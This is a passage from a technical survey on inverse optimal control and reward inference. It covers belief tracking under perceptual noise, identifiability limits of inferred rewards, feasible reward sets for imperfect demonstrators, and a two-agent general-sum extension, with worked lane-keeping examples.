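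For example, suppose a car is at 0, and the experimenter's distribution over the driver's estimate of its position has mean 0 and variance 0.04. The driver corrects half of any estimated deviation, and the motor noise has variance 0.01. The experimenter therefore expects the next position to have mean 0 and variance $0.25 \cdot 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The car then moves to $-0.1$. Misperception and motor noise contribute equally to the expected variance, so the best guess is that each caused half of the movement. This means the driver probably believed the car was at 0.1 and steered by $-0.05$. The experimenter multiplies the likelihood by the density of $-0.1$ under the predicted Gaussian, and uses the revised guess about the driver's belief to help predict the next step.

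Signal-dependent noise multiplies the random number $\varepsilon_t$ by the uncertain belief. The product of two Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so Schultheis and colleagues replace the resulting distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. If the driver also had proportional noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, the predicted variance would rise by $0.5^2 \cdot 0.5^2 \cdot 0.04 = 0.0025$.

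The approximation worked well in the reaching task. The symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution of trajectories and one estimated from 10,000 simulated movements was 0.0016. Replacing the signal-dependent noise with fixed noise of the same average size gave a divergence of 6.05.

### Recovering the costs of a reach

In the main test, a simulated arm with one joint reaches for a target. The cost is the squared final distance from the target plus penalties on final velocity (with weight $v$), final force ($f$) and effort ($r$). Schultheis and colleagues supplied the correct dynamics and noise levels, so the fit only had to find the three weights. They used 100 simulated reaches per fit and measured the error in the logarithm of each weight. The last column converts these errors into multiplicative factors, assuming natural logarithms.

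| Noise assumed in the fit | Error in log weight | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-dependent | 0.027 | 1.03 |
| Fixed, set to the true average size | 0.702 | 2.0 |
| No signal-dependent part | 1.766 | 5.8 |

The middle row is a demanding baseline because it uses the true average noise, which an experimenter wouldn't normally know. The comparison shows that the bias can be large, but the simulated arm followed exactly the model used in the fit.

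When the data contained only positions, the error in the effort weight was still 0.04, but the errors in the velocity and force weights rose to 0.11 and 0.26. The positions simulated with the estimated weights remained close to the data, and Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different weights can produce nearly the same movement. Penalties on final velocity and final force both make the hand arrive gently, so one penalty can plausibly substitute for the other.

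The method also recovered the effort weight in a model of rapid eye movements, with very few outliers, and generally came close to the true weights in 2,000 randomly generated problems. Schultheis and colleagues then applied it to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the inferred weights looked much like the monkey's, but this is weaker evidence because very different weights can produce similar positions.

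### Nonlinear movements and unseen actions

An arm with two joints has nonlinear dynamics, and a film of it shows its movements but not the muscle commands. The 2023 method of Straub and colleagues handles both difficulties. It first finds the actions that best explain each recorded change of state, and uses them only to choose where to linearise. A backward pass along the record then gives the agent's policy under the current parameters, and a forward pass gives an *extended Kalman filter*, which updates the agent's estimate using linearised dynamics and observations. Finally, the method linearises the joint dynamics of state and belief, and tracks the hidden belief as before. The agent's policy can also include the randomness of the causal-entropy model.

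The simulated agents plan with *iLQG*, a solver that repeatedly linearises and replans, while the fit linearises only once, around the recorded trajectory. If the experimenter can't see the full state, that trajectory is incomplete, so the fit has to run the iterative solver.

Straub and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, drawing 100 sets of parameters for each task and simulating 50 trajectories per set. The unknowns were the costs of effort and final velocity, and the levels of motor and observation noise. The baseline was a causal-entropy fit that used the same reconstructed actions but assumed the agent saw the state perfectly. The table gives the median error as a share of the true value.

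| Task | Belief tracking | Causal-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Navigating to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Part of the baseline's error comes from the reconstructed actions, but even with the true actions, it estimated the noise levels poorly in the reaching task. The new method's errors of 31% and 41% are also substantial, even though the simulated agents matched its assumptions.

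### Liking the light or needing to see

Perceptual uncertainty and preference can produce the same behaviour. Yeo, Franklin and Wolpert (2016), in *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough*, show that when the quality of sensory feedback depends on the movement, the best plan includes actions that improve that feedback. An observer could mistake these for actions the agent likes for their own sake.

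Straub and colleagues tested this with an agent that has to reach a target away from a light at horizontal position $x_1 = 5$. The standard deviation of the agent's observation noise is $\sigma|x_1 - 5|$, so with $\sigma = 0.2$ it is 1 at five units from the light and 0.1 at half a unit. The model can also include a running cost of $c(x_1 - 5)^2$, which represents a preference for being near the light.

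They simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $c = 0$. The agent first moved towards the light to find out where it was, then went to the target. Their method recovered values close to the true $\sigma$ and $c$. The baseline found the right target but explained the detour as a preference for that side of the room. The two explanations are distinguishable in principle because seeing badly in the dark also makes the agent's movements there more variable, while merely liking the light does not.

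This distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. If the whole room were bright, an agent that needed to see would go straight to the target, while one that liked the light might still make the detour.

### Training a family of policies

Belief tracking requires recomputing the agent's policy for every guess at the parameters. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, instead train one neural network to act well across a range of parameters. The network receives the agent's current belief and a parameter vector $\theta$, which describes the rewards, the noise and the agent's assumptions about the dynamics. Each training episode uses a new random $\theta$. Once trained, the network can supply the policy for any $\theta$ in the range without solving the control problem again.

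Kwon and colleagues call the agent "rational" rather than optimal because it may act sensibly on a false picture of the world. The experimenter knows the true dynamics and sees the states and actions, but not the agent's observations. The fit therefore samples 50 possible sequences of observations under the current $\theta$, works out the belief that each would produce, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average of

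$$\sum_t \big[\log p(y_t \mid x_t;\theta) + \log \pi(u_t \mid b_t;\theta)\big].$$

It then draws new samples with the updated $\theta$ and repeats. An earlier version under the same title, by Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), used only the most likely observation at each step. With symmetric noise, that observation is what an agent with perfect vision would see, so the method can't account for wrong turns caused by misleading observations.

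Both studies simulate a task from neuroscience in which an animal steers through a virtual world to a "firefly" that has briefly flashed on the ground. The animal can judge its speed, but not its position, from the ground texture, so it has to keep track of its distance from the target. Kwon and colleagues used 500 simulated trials, each with about 5 to 15 time steps, and their plots show estimates close to the true parameters. They report no numerical errors, and they include no baseline because they knew of no other method for this problem. In the one-dimensional version of the task, Daptardar and colleagues found that the true parameters almost always lay within their 95% confidence intervals.

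Inferring both rewards and mistaken beliefs is difficult because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent always covers 80% of the distance to its target in one push. It may know its own strength and have an effort weight of 0.25, or it may give effort no weight but believe that each push carries it 25% further than it really does. Observing two pushes barely helps to distinguish these explanations. If the squared distance counts after each push, the agent that weighs effort covers 83% of the distance with its first push, and the agent with the mistaken belief covers 80%. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that the joint problem is ill-posed in general and needs a sufficiently constrained model.

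This approach handles more general policies than belief tracking does, but any training error in the network carries over to the estimates. It also requires recorded actions, which Straub and colleagues do not need. They did not include this approach among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison of accuracy.

Training in advance also appears in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024). Cognitive scientists use a similar approach to explain how people understand each other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to Baker and colleagues, who in 2009 modelled how people infer each other's goals as inverse planning.

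### Unknown noise, unknown dynamics and recent work

Karg and colleagues estimate the noise levels and the costs together by searching for the parameters whose predicted average movement and variability match the data. Their simulated hand movement has 24 unknowns, and only 692 of 20,000 random starting points led to a best fit. Their algorithm restarts the search selectively and took 37 minutes on average, compared with almost 20 hours for their previous method. With one setting, it found a best fit in all ten runs, but with some others it often ended in local optima that fitted almost as well.

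These results concern how well the model reproduces the movement, not how close each parameter is to its true value. Multiplying all the cost weights by the same positive number doesn't change the behaviour, because the agent in this model always takes the best action for its current estimate. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this ambiguity of scale by fixing the weight on the final position at one. The data were the exact averages and covariances of the simulated model, whereas a real experiment would have to estimate them from a limited number of movements.

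The dynamics may be unknown as well, for example in recordings of brain activity. If a deviation halves at every step, the agent may be correcting half of it each time, or the deviation may be decaying by itself. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, show that when the task has no end, the dynamics and the costs can't be separated using only noisy recordings of the state. Recording some of the control signals helps, and so does a known deadline, because an agent's corrections change as the deadline approaches but natural decay does not. In their model, the agent sees its own state exactly, and only the experimenter sees it imperfectly.

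Other recent work aims for *consistent* estimates, which approach the true values as the amount of data grows. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) addresses random transitions, and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) addresses noisy observations. Such guarantees would be useful here because the Gaussian approximations can leave a bias that more data won't remove. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate when a belief has several peaks, such as when a person thinks an object could be in either of two places.

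Researchers have applied these methods to people, but such studies can't measure recovery error. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applies inverse optimal control to a newer kind of perception experiment that could replace many tedious separate trials. In movement research more broadly, researchers still often choose the cost themselves, and the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes the standard framework with a user-defined cost function.

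Models of how people move are also still changing. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) combines feedback with commands planned in advance. If people rely on such plans, researchers who assume pure feedback when fitting a reward function may misread the effects of those plans as preferences.

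## What one agent's demonstrations can and cannot determine

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a fitted reward can reproduce a driver's steering perfectly and still be wrong. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, but others change what a robot would do on a different road.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

The simplest change is a constant. If every step earns 3 extra units of reward, every drive of 100 steps earns 300 more, and the best drive is still the best. (A constant does matter if the driver can choose when to stop.)

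A less obvious change is to add $\phi(x_t) - \phi(x_{t-1})$ to the reward at each step, where $\phi$ is any function of the state. These terms telescope, so their sum along the path is $\phi(x_T) - \phi(x_0)$. The starting state is fixed, so behaviour stays the same if $\phi$ has the same value at every possible final state, or if the end is too far away to matter.

For example, let a car's deviation from the lane centre follow $x' = x + u$, with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step and no deadline. Adding $(x+u)^2 - x^2$ to this cost gives $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, which penalizes the deviation after each move instead of before it. The best action is $-0.618x$ under both costs.

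The two costs stop being equivalent if the dynamics change. The second cost expands to $x^2 + 2xu + 2u^2$. If a fault halves the effect of steering, so that $x' = x + 0.5u$, the best action becomes $-0.78x$ under the first cost and $-0.67x$ under the second, because the terms added in the second cost cancel only under the old dynamics.

Different reward features can also have the same values throughout the demonstrations. On a road with lanes three metres wide, a driver who prefers the centre of the lane and one who prefers to be 1.5 metres from the kerb behave identically. On a four-metre lane, they drive half a metre apart. Observing a drive on the wider lane might therefore distinguish the two preferences, which more drives on the first road would not do.

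In a local fit with a linear reward, these ambiguities have the same cause. If some combination of features has no slope or curvature at any demonstration, adding it to the reward doesn't change the quadratic likelihood.

### Scale and noise

The scale of the reward is a separate problem. Let the cost in the lane example be $qx^2 + ru^2$. With no deadline, the least remaining cost is $Px^2$, and the driver corrects a fixed share $k$ of the deviation:

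$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{P}{P+r}.$$

Doubling $q$ and $r$ doubles $P$ and leaves $k$ unchanged. The average correction therefore gives only the ratio of the weights, $q/r = k^2/(1-k)$. A correction of 0.618 means the weights are equal, but they could both be 1 or both be 50. The ratio is also sensitive to errors in $k$. Near 0.618, an error of 0.01 changes it by about 6%.

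If the driver follows the maximum-entropy model, the variance of the actions provides the missing information. In each state this variance is $v = 1/(2(P+r))$, which is 0.19 when both weights are 1 and half that when both are 2. The observer can compute $r = (1-k)/(2v)$ and then solve for $q$.

But this determines the weights only relative to the driver's noise level. If the model divides every cost by a noise level $\tau$, a driver with weights of 2 and $\tau = 2$ behaves exactly like one with weights of 1 and $\tau = 1$, so the demonstrations can't distinguish steadier driving from stronger preferences. This doesn't matter if a robot only needs to find the best plan, but it does matter when comparing how strongly two people care about something.

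An agent that makes no mistakes reveals even less. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* gives the example of an agent that always chooses $a = 0$, which is optimal for both a cost of $a^2$ and a cost of $a^4$. A noisy agent's actions would help the observer distinguish the two, because $a^4$ hardly penalises small deviations but penalises large ones heavily.

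### When a deadline helps

A deadline makes the driver's corrections change over time, and these changes help determine the ratios of the reward weights. In the earlier three-step example, the corrections were 0.615, 0.6 and 0.5. At the last step, only the action and the final position matter, so a correction of 0.5 means that their weights are equal. The correction of 0.6 one step earlier then implies that intermediate positions have the same weight too. The common scale of the weights is still unknown.

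Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, work out the general conditions in continuous time. The dynamics are $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, and the cost has three unknown matrices:

$$x(T)^TFx(T) + \int_0^T \big(x^TQx + u^TRu\big)\,dt.$$

The observer knows the dynamics and the agent's exact feedback rule $u = K(t)x$ at every moment. The observer again cannot recover the common scale, so at least one of the matrices has to be known in advance.

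| Known | Recovered | Condition for a unique answer |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ and $F$ | $R$ | The rows of $K(t)$ are linearly independent over the whole period (necessary and sufficient) |
| $F$ | $R$ | $FB$ has full column rank (sufficient) |
| $R$ and $F$ | $Q$ | The system is controllable (sufficient) |
| $R$ and $Q$ | $F$ | The system is controllable (sufficient) |
| $R$ | $Q$ and $F$ | The system is controllable and a matrix built from $A$ and $B$ has full column rank (sufficient) |

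The first condition fails if two identical motors push the same cart. They always push in the same proportion, so the observer can't separate the cost of using each motor from an extra cost of using both together. *Controllable* means that the actions can move the system from any state to any other. Drivers, for example, may dislike rain, but they can't change the weather, so their driving doesn't show how much they dislike it.

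If the rows of $K(t)$ are independent, the observer can find $R$ from a few well-chosen moments in the record, and sometimes from a single one. However, Cao and colleagues assume $K(t)$ is known exactly and leave noisy data to future work. Even when the answer is unique, a small error in $K(t)$ could cause a large error in the weights.

### Comparisons between distant options

Local optimality adds an ambiguity because a local fit can't compare one local optimum with another. If a driver pays a five-euro toll to save ten minutes, a local fit reveals nothing about the weight of the toll. An observer who assumes that the driver chose the best route can infer that, if the routes are otherwise alike, one euro matters no more to this driver than two minutes.

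In a local fit, the demonstrations don't determine the toll's weight. If the fit penalises large weights, it sets the toll's weight to zero, and a robot that plans with this reward will ignore tolls. An observer should therefore check which features had any slope or curvature in the demonstrations before using the reward to choose between routes.

### Flaws and preferences

The inequality about the toll holds only if the driver knew about the free road. Otherwise the choice shows ignorance instead of a preference. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour. Here are three explanations of a driver who always steers by $-0.618x$:

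- The driver wants to minimise $x^2 + u^2$ and does so perfectly.
- The driver wants to maximise $x^2 + u^2$ and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The driver wants nothing and steers by $-0.618x$ out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same action in every state, so observing more of the steering can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Flipping two signs turns a computer program for the first explanation into one for the second, and adds almost nothing to its length. In general, absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour, and that these can't come from the behaviour itself.

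One reply is that the assumptions can be fairly weak. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, using either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

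Assuming local optimality also means assuming that the driver plans small adjustments well. This is less plausible for a learner who steers too timidly, and the fitted reward will represent the timid steering as a dislike of effort.

### Sets of feasible rewards

An observer can report all the rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of choosing one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe this *feasible reward set* as the common framework in recent theory. If the expert is optimal, the set contains every reward under which the expert's policy earns as much as the best possible policy. If the expert is imperfect, the policy must instead fall short of the best by an amount within a known range. The set usually remains infinite however many demonstrations there are, but the observer can see from it what is still uncertain.

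Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set can't be learned efficiently when the state space is large or continuous, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose grading each reward by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it, with a smaller shortfall meaning a more compatible reward. When the program must explore to learn the transitions, the number of samples needed to grade rewards grows roughly with the square of the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

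Nakano (2026), in *Inverse Stochastic Control via Generalized Schrödinger Problems*, uses the same shortfall to choose a single cost for a continuous-time system with noise, even when the observed behaviour isn't optimal. In a small example with a cost of $10x^2 + \theta u^2$ and an optimal agent, the shortfall is zero only at the true value, $\theta = 1$. The example fixes the weight on $x^2$. If both weights could vary, shrinking them towards zero would make any agent's shortfall vanish.

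Minimising the shortfall doesn't distinguish a demonstrator's flaws from their preferences, though. Suppose both weights in the lane example are really 1, but a timid driver corrects only half of each deviation instead of 0.618. If the observer fixes $q = 1$, the shortfall is zero at $r = 2$, so the estimated weight on effort is twice the true value.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from demonstrators who are all imperfect. The observer states an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Each bound gives a set of feasible rewards, and the true reward must lie where the sets overlap.

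The lane example shows how well this can work. Suppose the observer also sees an abrupt driver, who corrects three quarters of each deviation. Starting from a deviation of 1, the timid and abrupt drivers each incur a total cost of 1.667, while the optimum is 1.618. If the observer fixes $q = 1$ and knows that neither driver's cost exceeds the optimum by more than 0.05, the timid driver's behaviour is compatible with any $r$ between 0.99 and 3.31, and the abrupt driver's with any $r$ between 0.05 and 1.01. Only values between 0.99 and 1.01 fit both. Treating the drivers as optimal would have given $r = 2$ for the timid driver and $r = 0.44$ for the abrupt one.

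The result depends heavily on the bounds. If the observer allows a loss of 0.1, any $r$ from 0.66 to 1.29 fits both drivers, but if the observer allows only 0.04, no value does.

Kim and colleagues prove general versions of these results for problems with finitely many states. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the demonstrator's bound is small enough and they spend enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has tried before. Kim and colleagues also show that the observer can recover the rewards that make optimal behaviour optimal without seeing anyone close to optimal. This requires every seriously wrong reward to conflict with some demonstrator whose bound is nearly tight, like the 0.05 bounds above.

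The experiment used a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. The table shows how much worse the truly optimal behaviour scored under the learned reward than the behaviour that maximises that reward.

| Demonstrators | Overlapping feasible sets | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
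| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method hardly improved because it gives more weight to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignore any given portal. One weakness of the measure is that a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero, because it makes all behaviour optimal. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the feasible set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

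A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. With all five demonstrators, the new method scored the correct sequence higher 75% of the time when the alternative had at most one error. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32% across different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

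In practice, the observer may not know the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by how well the learned reward performs on validation data. Measuring that performance requires some other way to tell good behaviour from bad, so the observer still needs the outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann identified as necessary.

### Requiring global optimality

*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Levine and Koltun. Wang, Zhang and Ringh object that methods based on first-order conditions find a cost under which the demonstration is only locally optimal. A controller that minimises this cost may behave differently from the expert, like the robot that treats toll roads as free. Rewards learned from local optima led to good global plans in Levine and Koltun's planar test, but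 this is not guaranteed in general.

Wang, Zhang and Ringh consider an agent that minimises its expected discounted cost over an infinite horizon, where the cost at step $t$ has weight $\alpha^{t-1}$. They describe a policy by its *occupation measure*, which gives the discounted time the system spends at each combination of state and action. The total cost is proportional to the average of the cost function under this measure. The transitions add only a balance condition, much as water flowing into a junction must flow out again. The cost and the balance condition are both linear in the measure, so even a problem with nonlinear dynamics and random transitions becomes a linear program, although one with infinitely many unknowns.

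The linear program comes with a test for global optimality. For a cost $\ell$ and a function $V$ of the state, let

$$\psi(x,a) = \ell(x,a) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')] - V(x).$$

If $V$ is the least possible remaining cost, $\psi$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. A policy is optimal if some $V$ makes $\psi$ zero wherever the policy goes and nowhere negative. In the lane example with equal weights and no discounting, $V = 1.618x^2$ gives

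$$\psi = 2.618\,(u + 0.618x)^2,$$

which is zero for the best action and positive for every other action, however far away.

Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, had already used this kind of test for deterministic systems in continuous time. They point out that the same conditions apply whether one is solving for behaviour given a known cost (the forward problem) or for the cost given known behaviour (the inverse problem).

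To infer the cost, Wang, Zhang and Ringh choose feature weights and a function $V$ to minimize the average of $\psi$ over the demonstrations. They require $\psi$ to be nonnegative everywhere and its integral over all states and actions to be at least 1. Without the second requirement, a constant cost would minimize this average, because it makes $\psi$ zero everywhere and every path optimal.

The method approximates $\psi$ and $V$ by polynomials because a computer can't check infinitely many states and actions one at a time. It then requires $\psi$ to be a sum of squares, plus other sums of squares multiplied by factors such as $(x - x_{\min})(x_{\max} - x)$. These factors are nonnegative within the permitted range, so $\psi$ is too. The resulting problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck at an inferior solution. The method also never has to solve the agent's planning problem.

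### What consistency guarantees

Wang, Zhang and Ringh prove that the method is consistent in the sense that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost as the polynomial degree and the number of demonstrations grow. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if the true ones are unique up to scale, and the proof doesn't include conditions under which this holds. For instance, if the features include $xu$ as well as $x^2$ and $u^2$, the cost can contain telescoping terms like those in the lane example, and the method may return any of the equivalent costs.

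In simulations, the method recovered known weights well. For an inverted pendulum, the error fell to about 5% with around 100 samples, or 2% with higher-degree polynomials. More data didn't reduce it further because the remaining error came from the polynomial approximation. The method worked even though the pendulum's deterministic dynamics violated one of the theorem's assumptions. In another test, the pendulum differed by 5% from the model used in the fit and started outside the range of the training data. A controller based on the learned cost still did better than a neural network that copied the expert's actions.

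The guarantee requires known transitions and an expert who is globally optimal and always takes the same action in the same state. The driver with a poor map is not globally optimal. Since $\psi$ can't be negative on any road, the method has to find a cost that makes the driver's habitual route the best one. Local methods avoid this distortion.

Ordinary scatter in the actions also biases the estimates. Suppose the driver's actions in the lane example vary around $-0.618x$ with standard deviation 0.2, the recorded positions are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and the actions are limited to the same range. Without discounting, the method estimates a correction of 0.675 instead of 0.618 and a ratio $q/r$ of 1.4 instead of 1, however much data it has.

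The method also requires much more computation as the system grows. The pendulum has three variables, so a polynomial of degree 10 has 286 coefficients. A two-joint arm has six variables, counting angles, velocities and torques, and needs 8,008 coefficients. A six-joint arm needs about 13 million. Levine and Koltun's recursion doesn't have this problem.

A 2026 extension, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, handles noisy measurements of states and actions. When $\psi$ is a polynomial, the fit depends on the data only through averages of powers and products, such as the average of $x^2$ or $xu$. Independent noise with a known distribution changes these averages predictably. For example, noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 adds 0.04 to the average square, and the observer can subtract this amount. In the lane example, if the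 scatter came from a camera that measured the actions imprecisely, this correction would restore the correct ratio of 1. The method corrects higher powers in the same way, starting from the lowest, and uses the known transitions as a further check on the averages.

The extension also covers deterministic dynamics and experts who choose randomly, as long as every action they choose is optimal. The observer can learn the size of the measurement noise by calibrating the camera, but has no similar way to measure a driver's own mistakes, so the method still needs an expert who doesn't make any.

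## Two interacting agents with separate rewards

The methods so far assume a single decision-maker. When two drivers merge into the same lane, the best action for each depends on what the other is about to do, and the observer must infer two rewards from one recording. Earlier work mostly avoided this by reducing the interaction to a single-agent problem in one of two ways.

### Moving obstacles and single controllers

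In the obstacle shortcut, the observer treats the other agents' recorded paths as fixed and fits one driver's reward to that driver's actions alone, using CIOC unchanged. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, used this shortcut to test whether drivers are considerate. They used the quadratic approximation to fit rewards to 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway, first with features such as speed, comfort and closeness to other cars, and then with an added feature for the inconvenience to another driver. On 53 further lane changes, the reward with the added feature produced paths closer to the real ones. An obstacle fit can therefore detect concern for others if the observer supplies a feature for it.

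Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, point out that other drivers react to what a car does, and that autonomous cars which ignore this are defensive and hard to interpret. Their planner takes these reactions into account. But according to Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Sadigh and colleagues still inferred the drivers' rewards by treating other cars as obstacles that don't react.

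The same is true of Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, who used the learned rewards in a game where each driver maximises

$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}.$$

A driver with $\varphi = 0$ is selfish, one with $\varphi = 45°$ weights both rewards equally, and one with a negative $\varphi$ wants the other to do badly. On 92 real merges, modeling the drivers as selfish players in a game reduced squared prediction error by 5% compared with a single-agent baseline. Estimating each driver's $\varphi$ during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling how drivers weigh each other's interests. Rewards from an obstacle fit helped with prediction, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

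The single-controller shortcut treats all the agents as one. The observer combines their actions into a single list and again applies CIOC. This assumes that the agents share one reward and that each agent knows the others' current actions. Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled pedestrians around a mobile robot in this way in 2016.

Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila avoid both shortcuts in *Diversity in Action*. Their method, GS-CIOC, extends CIOC to two agents that have separate rewards and can't see each other's current action. "GS" stands for "general-sum", which means the rewards may agree, conflict or be largely unrelated. Neumeyer (Muench's later name) and colleagues extended the method to any number of agents in 2021.

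### The other agent as a source of randomness

GS-CIOC assumes deterministic physics, so the current state and both actions determine the next state exactly. But agent 1 chooses $u_1$ without knowing $u_2$. Agent 2 follows a random policy $\pi_2(u_2 \mid x)$, so from agent 1's point of view the next state is random, much as it is for a driver in gusty wind. The soft Bellman recursion for random transitions therefore applies, with the average taken over the other agent's action:

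$$Q_1(x, u_1) = \mathbb{E}_{u_2 \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_1(x', u_1, u_2) + V_1(x')\big].$$

Here $x$ is the current joint state of both agents and $x'$ is the next joint state. As before, $V_1$ is the soft maximum of $Q_1$ over agent 1's actions, and $\pi_1$ is proportional to $e^{Q_1}$. The equations for agent 2 are the same but use its own reward.

These equations are circular because $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ depend on each other at the same step, which generally makes them very hard to solve. GS-CIOC makes them manageable by expanding both rewards to second order around the recorded trajectory and linearising the dynamics, as CIOC does for one agent.

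Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $x$ now stand for departures from the record. For agent 1, the reward at this step plus the value of continuing is approximately

$$-\tfrac12 u_1^T\Lambda_{11}u_1 - u_1^T\Lambda_{12}u_2 + u_1^Tc_1(x) + \text{terms without } u_1.$$

If the reward doesn't mix states with actions, the matrices are

$$\Lambda_{11} = -\frac{\partial^2 r_1}{\partial u_1^2} - B_1^T\frac{\partial^2 (r_1 + V_1)}{\partial x_1'^2}B_1, \qquad \Lambda_{12} = -\frac{\partial^2 r_1}{\partial u_1\partial u_2} - B_1^T\frac{\partial^2 (r_1+V_1)}{\partial x_1'\partial x_2'}B_2,$$

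where $B_k$ is the effect of agent $k$'s action on its own next state $x_k'$. The matrix $\Lambda_{11}$ measures how sharply agent 1's prospects fall as its action moves away from the best one. $\Lambda_{12}$ measures how agent 2's action shifts what is best for agent 1. The vector $c_1(x)$ contains the slopes at the record and the influence of the current state, and it is linear in $x$ apart from a constant.

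Suppose agent 2's policy is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_2$. Averaging over $u_2$ replaces it with $\mu_2$ in the cross term, and the spread of agent 2's actions adds only a constant. $Q_1$ is then quadratic in $u_1$, so agent 1's policy is also Gaussian:

$$u_1 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\Lambda_{11}^{-1}(c_1(x) - \Lambda_{12}\mu_2),\; \Lambda_{11}^{-1}\big).$$

The same argument applies to agent 2, so the assumption of Gaussian policies is consistent. (Neumeyer and colleagues print the precision matrix of this Gaussian without the minus signs, which a programmer has to restore.)

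Only the means depend on each other, and they do so linearly. One system of equations gives both:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Lambda_{11} & \Lambda_{12}\\ \Lambda_{21} & \Lambda_{22}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\mu_1\\ \mu_2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}c_1(x)\\ c_2(x)\end{bmatrix}.$$

The system's top row comes from agent 1's reward and its bottom row from agent 2's, so $\Lambda_{21}$ need not be the transpose of $\Lambda_{12}$. In each state, solving this system replaces the search for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other.

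In the solution, each agent's mean action is a linear function of both agents' states, for example $\mu_2 = \nu + \Pi x_1 + \Omega x_2$. The matrix $\Pi$ describes how agent 2 reacts when agent 1 is away from its recorded position. Substituting both policies gives a value function that is again quadratic in the state, and the program passes it back to the previous step. The value that agent 1 places on its next position therefore includes agent 2's reaction to that position, which makes this feedback play.

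### Leading a follower

A two-step example shows how one agent can exploit another's reaction. Two agents start at 0 on a line, and agent $k$'s action $u_k$ moves it from $x_k$ to $x_k' = x_k + u_k$. At each step, agent 2's penalty is the squared distance between the two agents plus the square of its own action. Agent 1's goal is for agent 2 to reach the point 1, so agent 1's penalty is agent 2's squared distance from 1 plus $0.1u_1^2$.

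In the last step, agent 1 can't influence agent 2, because they move at the same time. It stays where it is, and agent 2 closes half the gap between them. In the first step, agent 1 knows that agent 2 will do this. The linear system for the first step is

$$0.7\mu_1 + 0.5\mu_2 = 1, \qquad -3\mu_1 + 5\mu_2 = 0,$$

with the solution $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0.6$. Agent 1 walks to 1, and agent 2 follows to 0.6 and then to 0.8.

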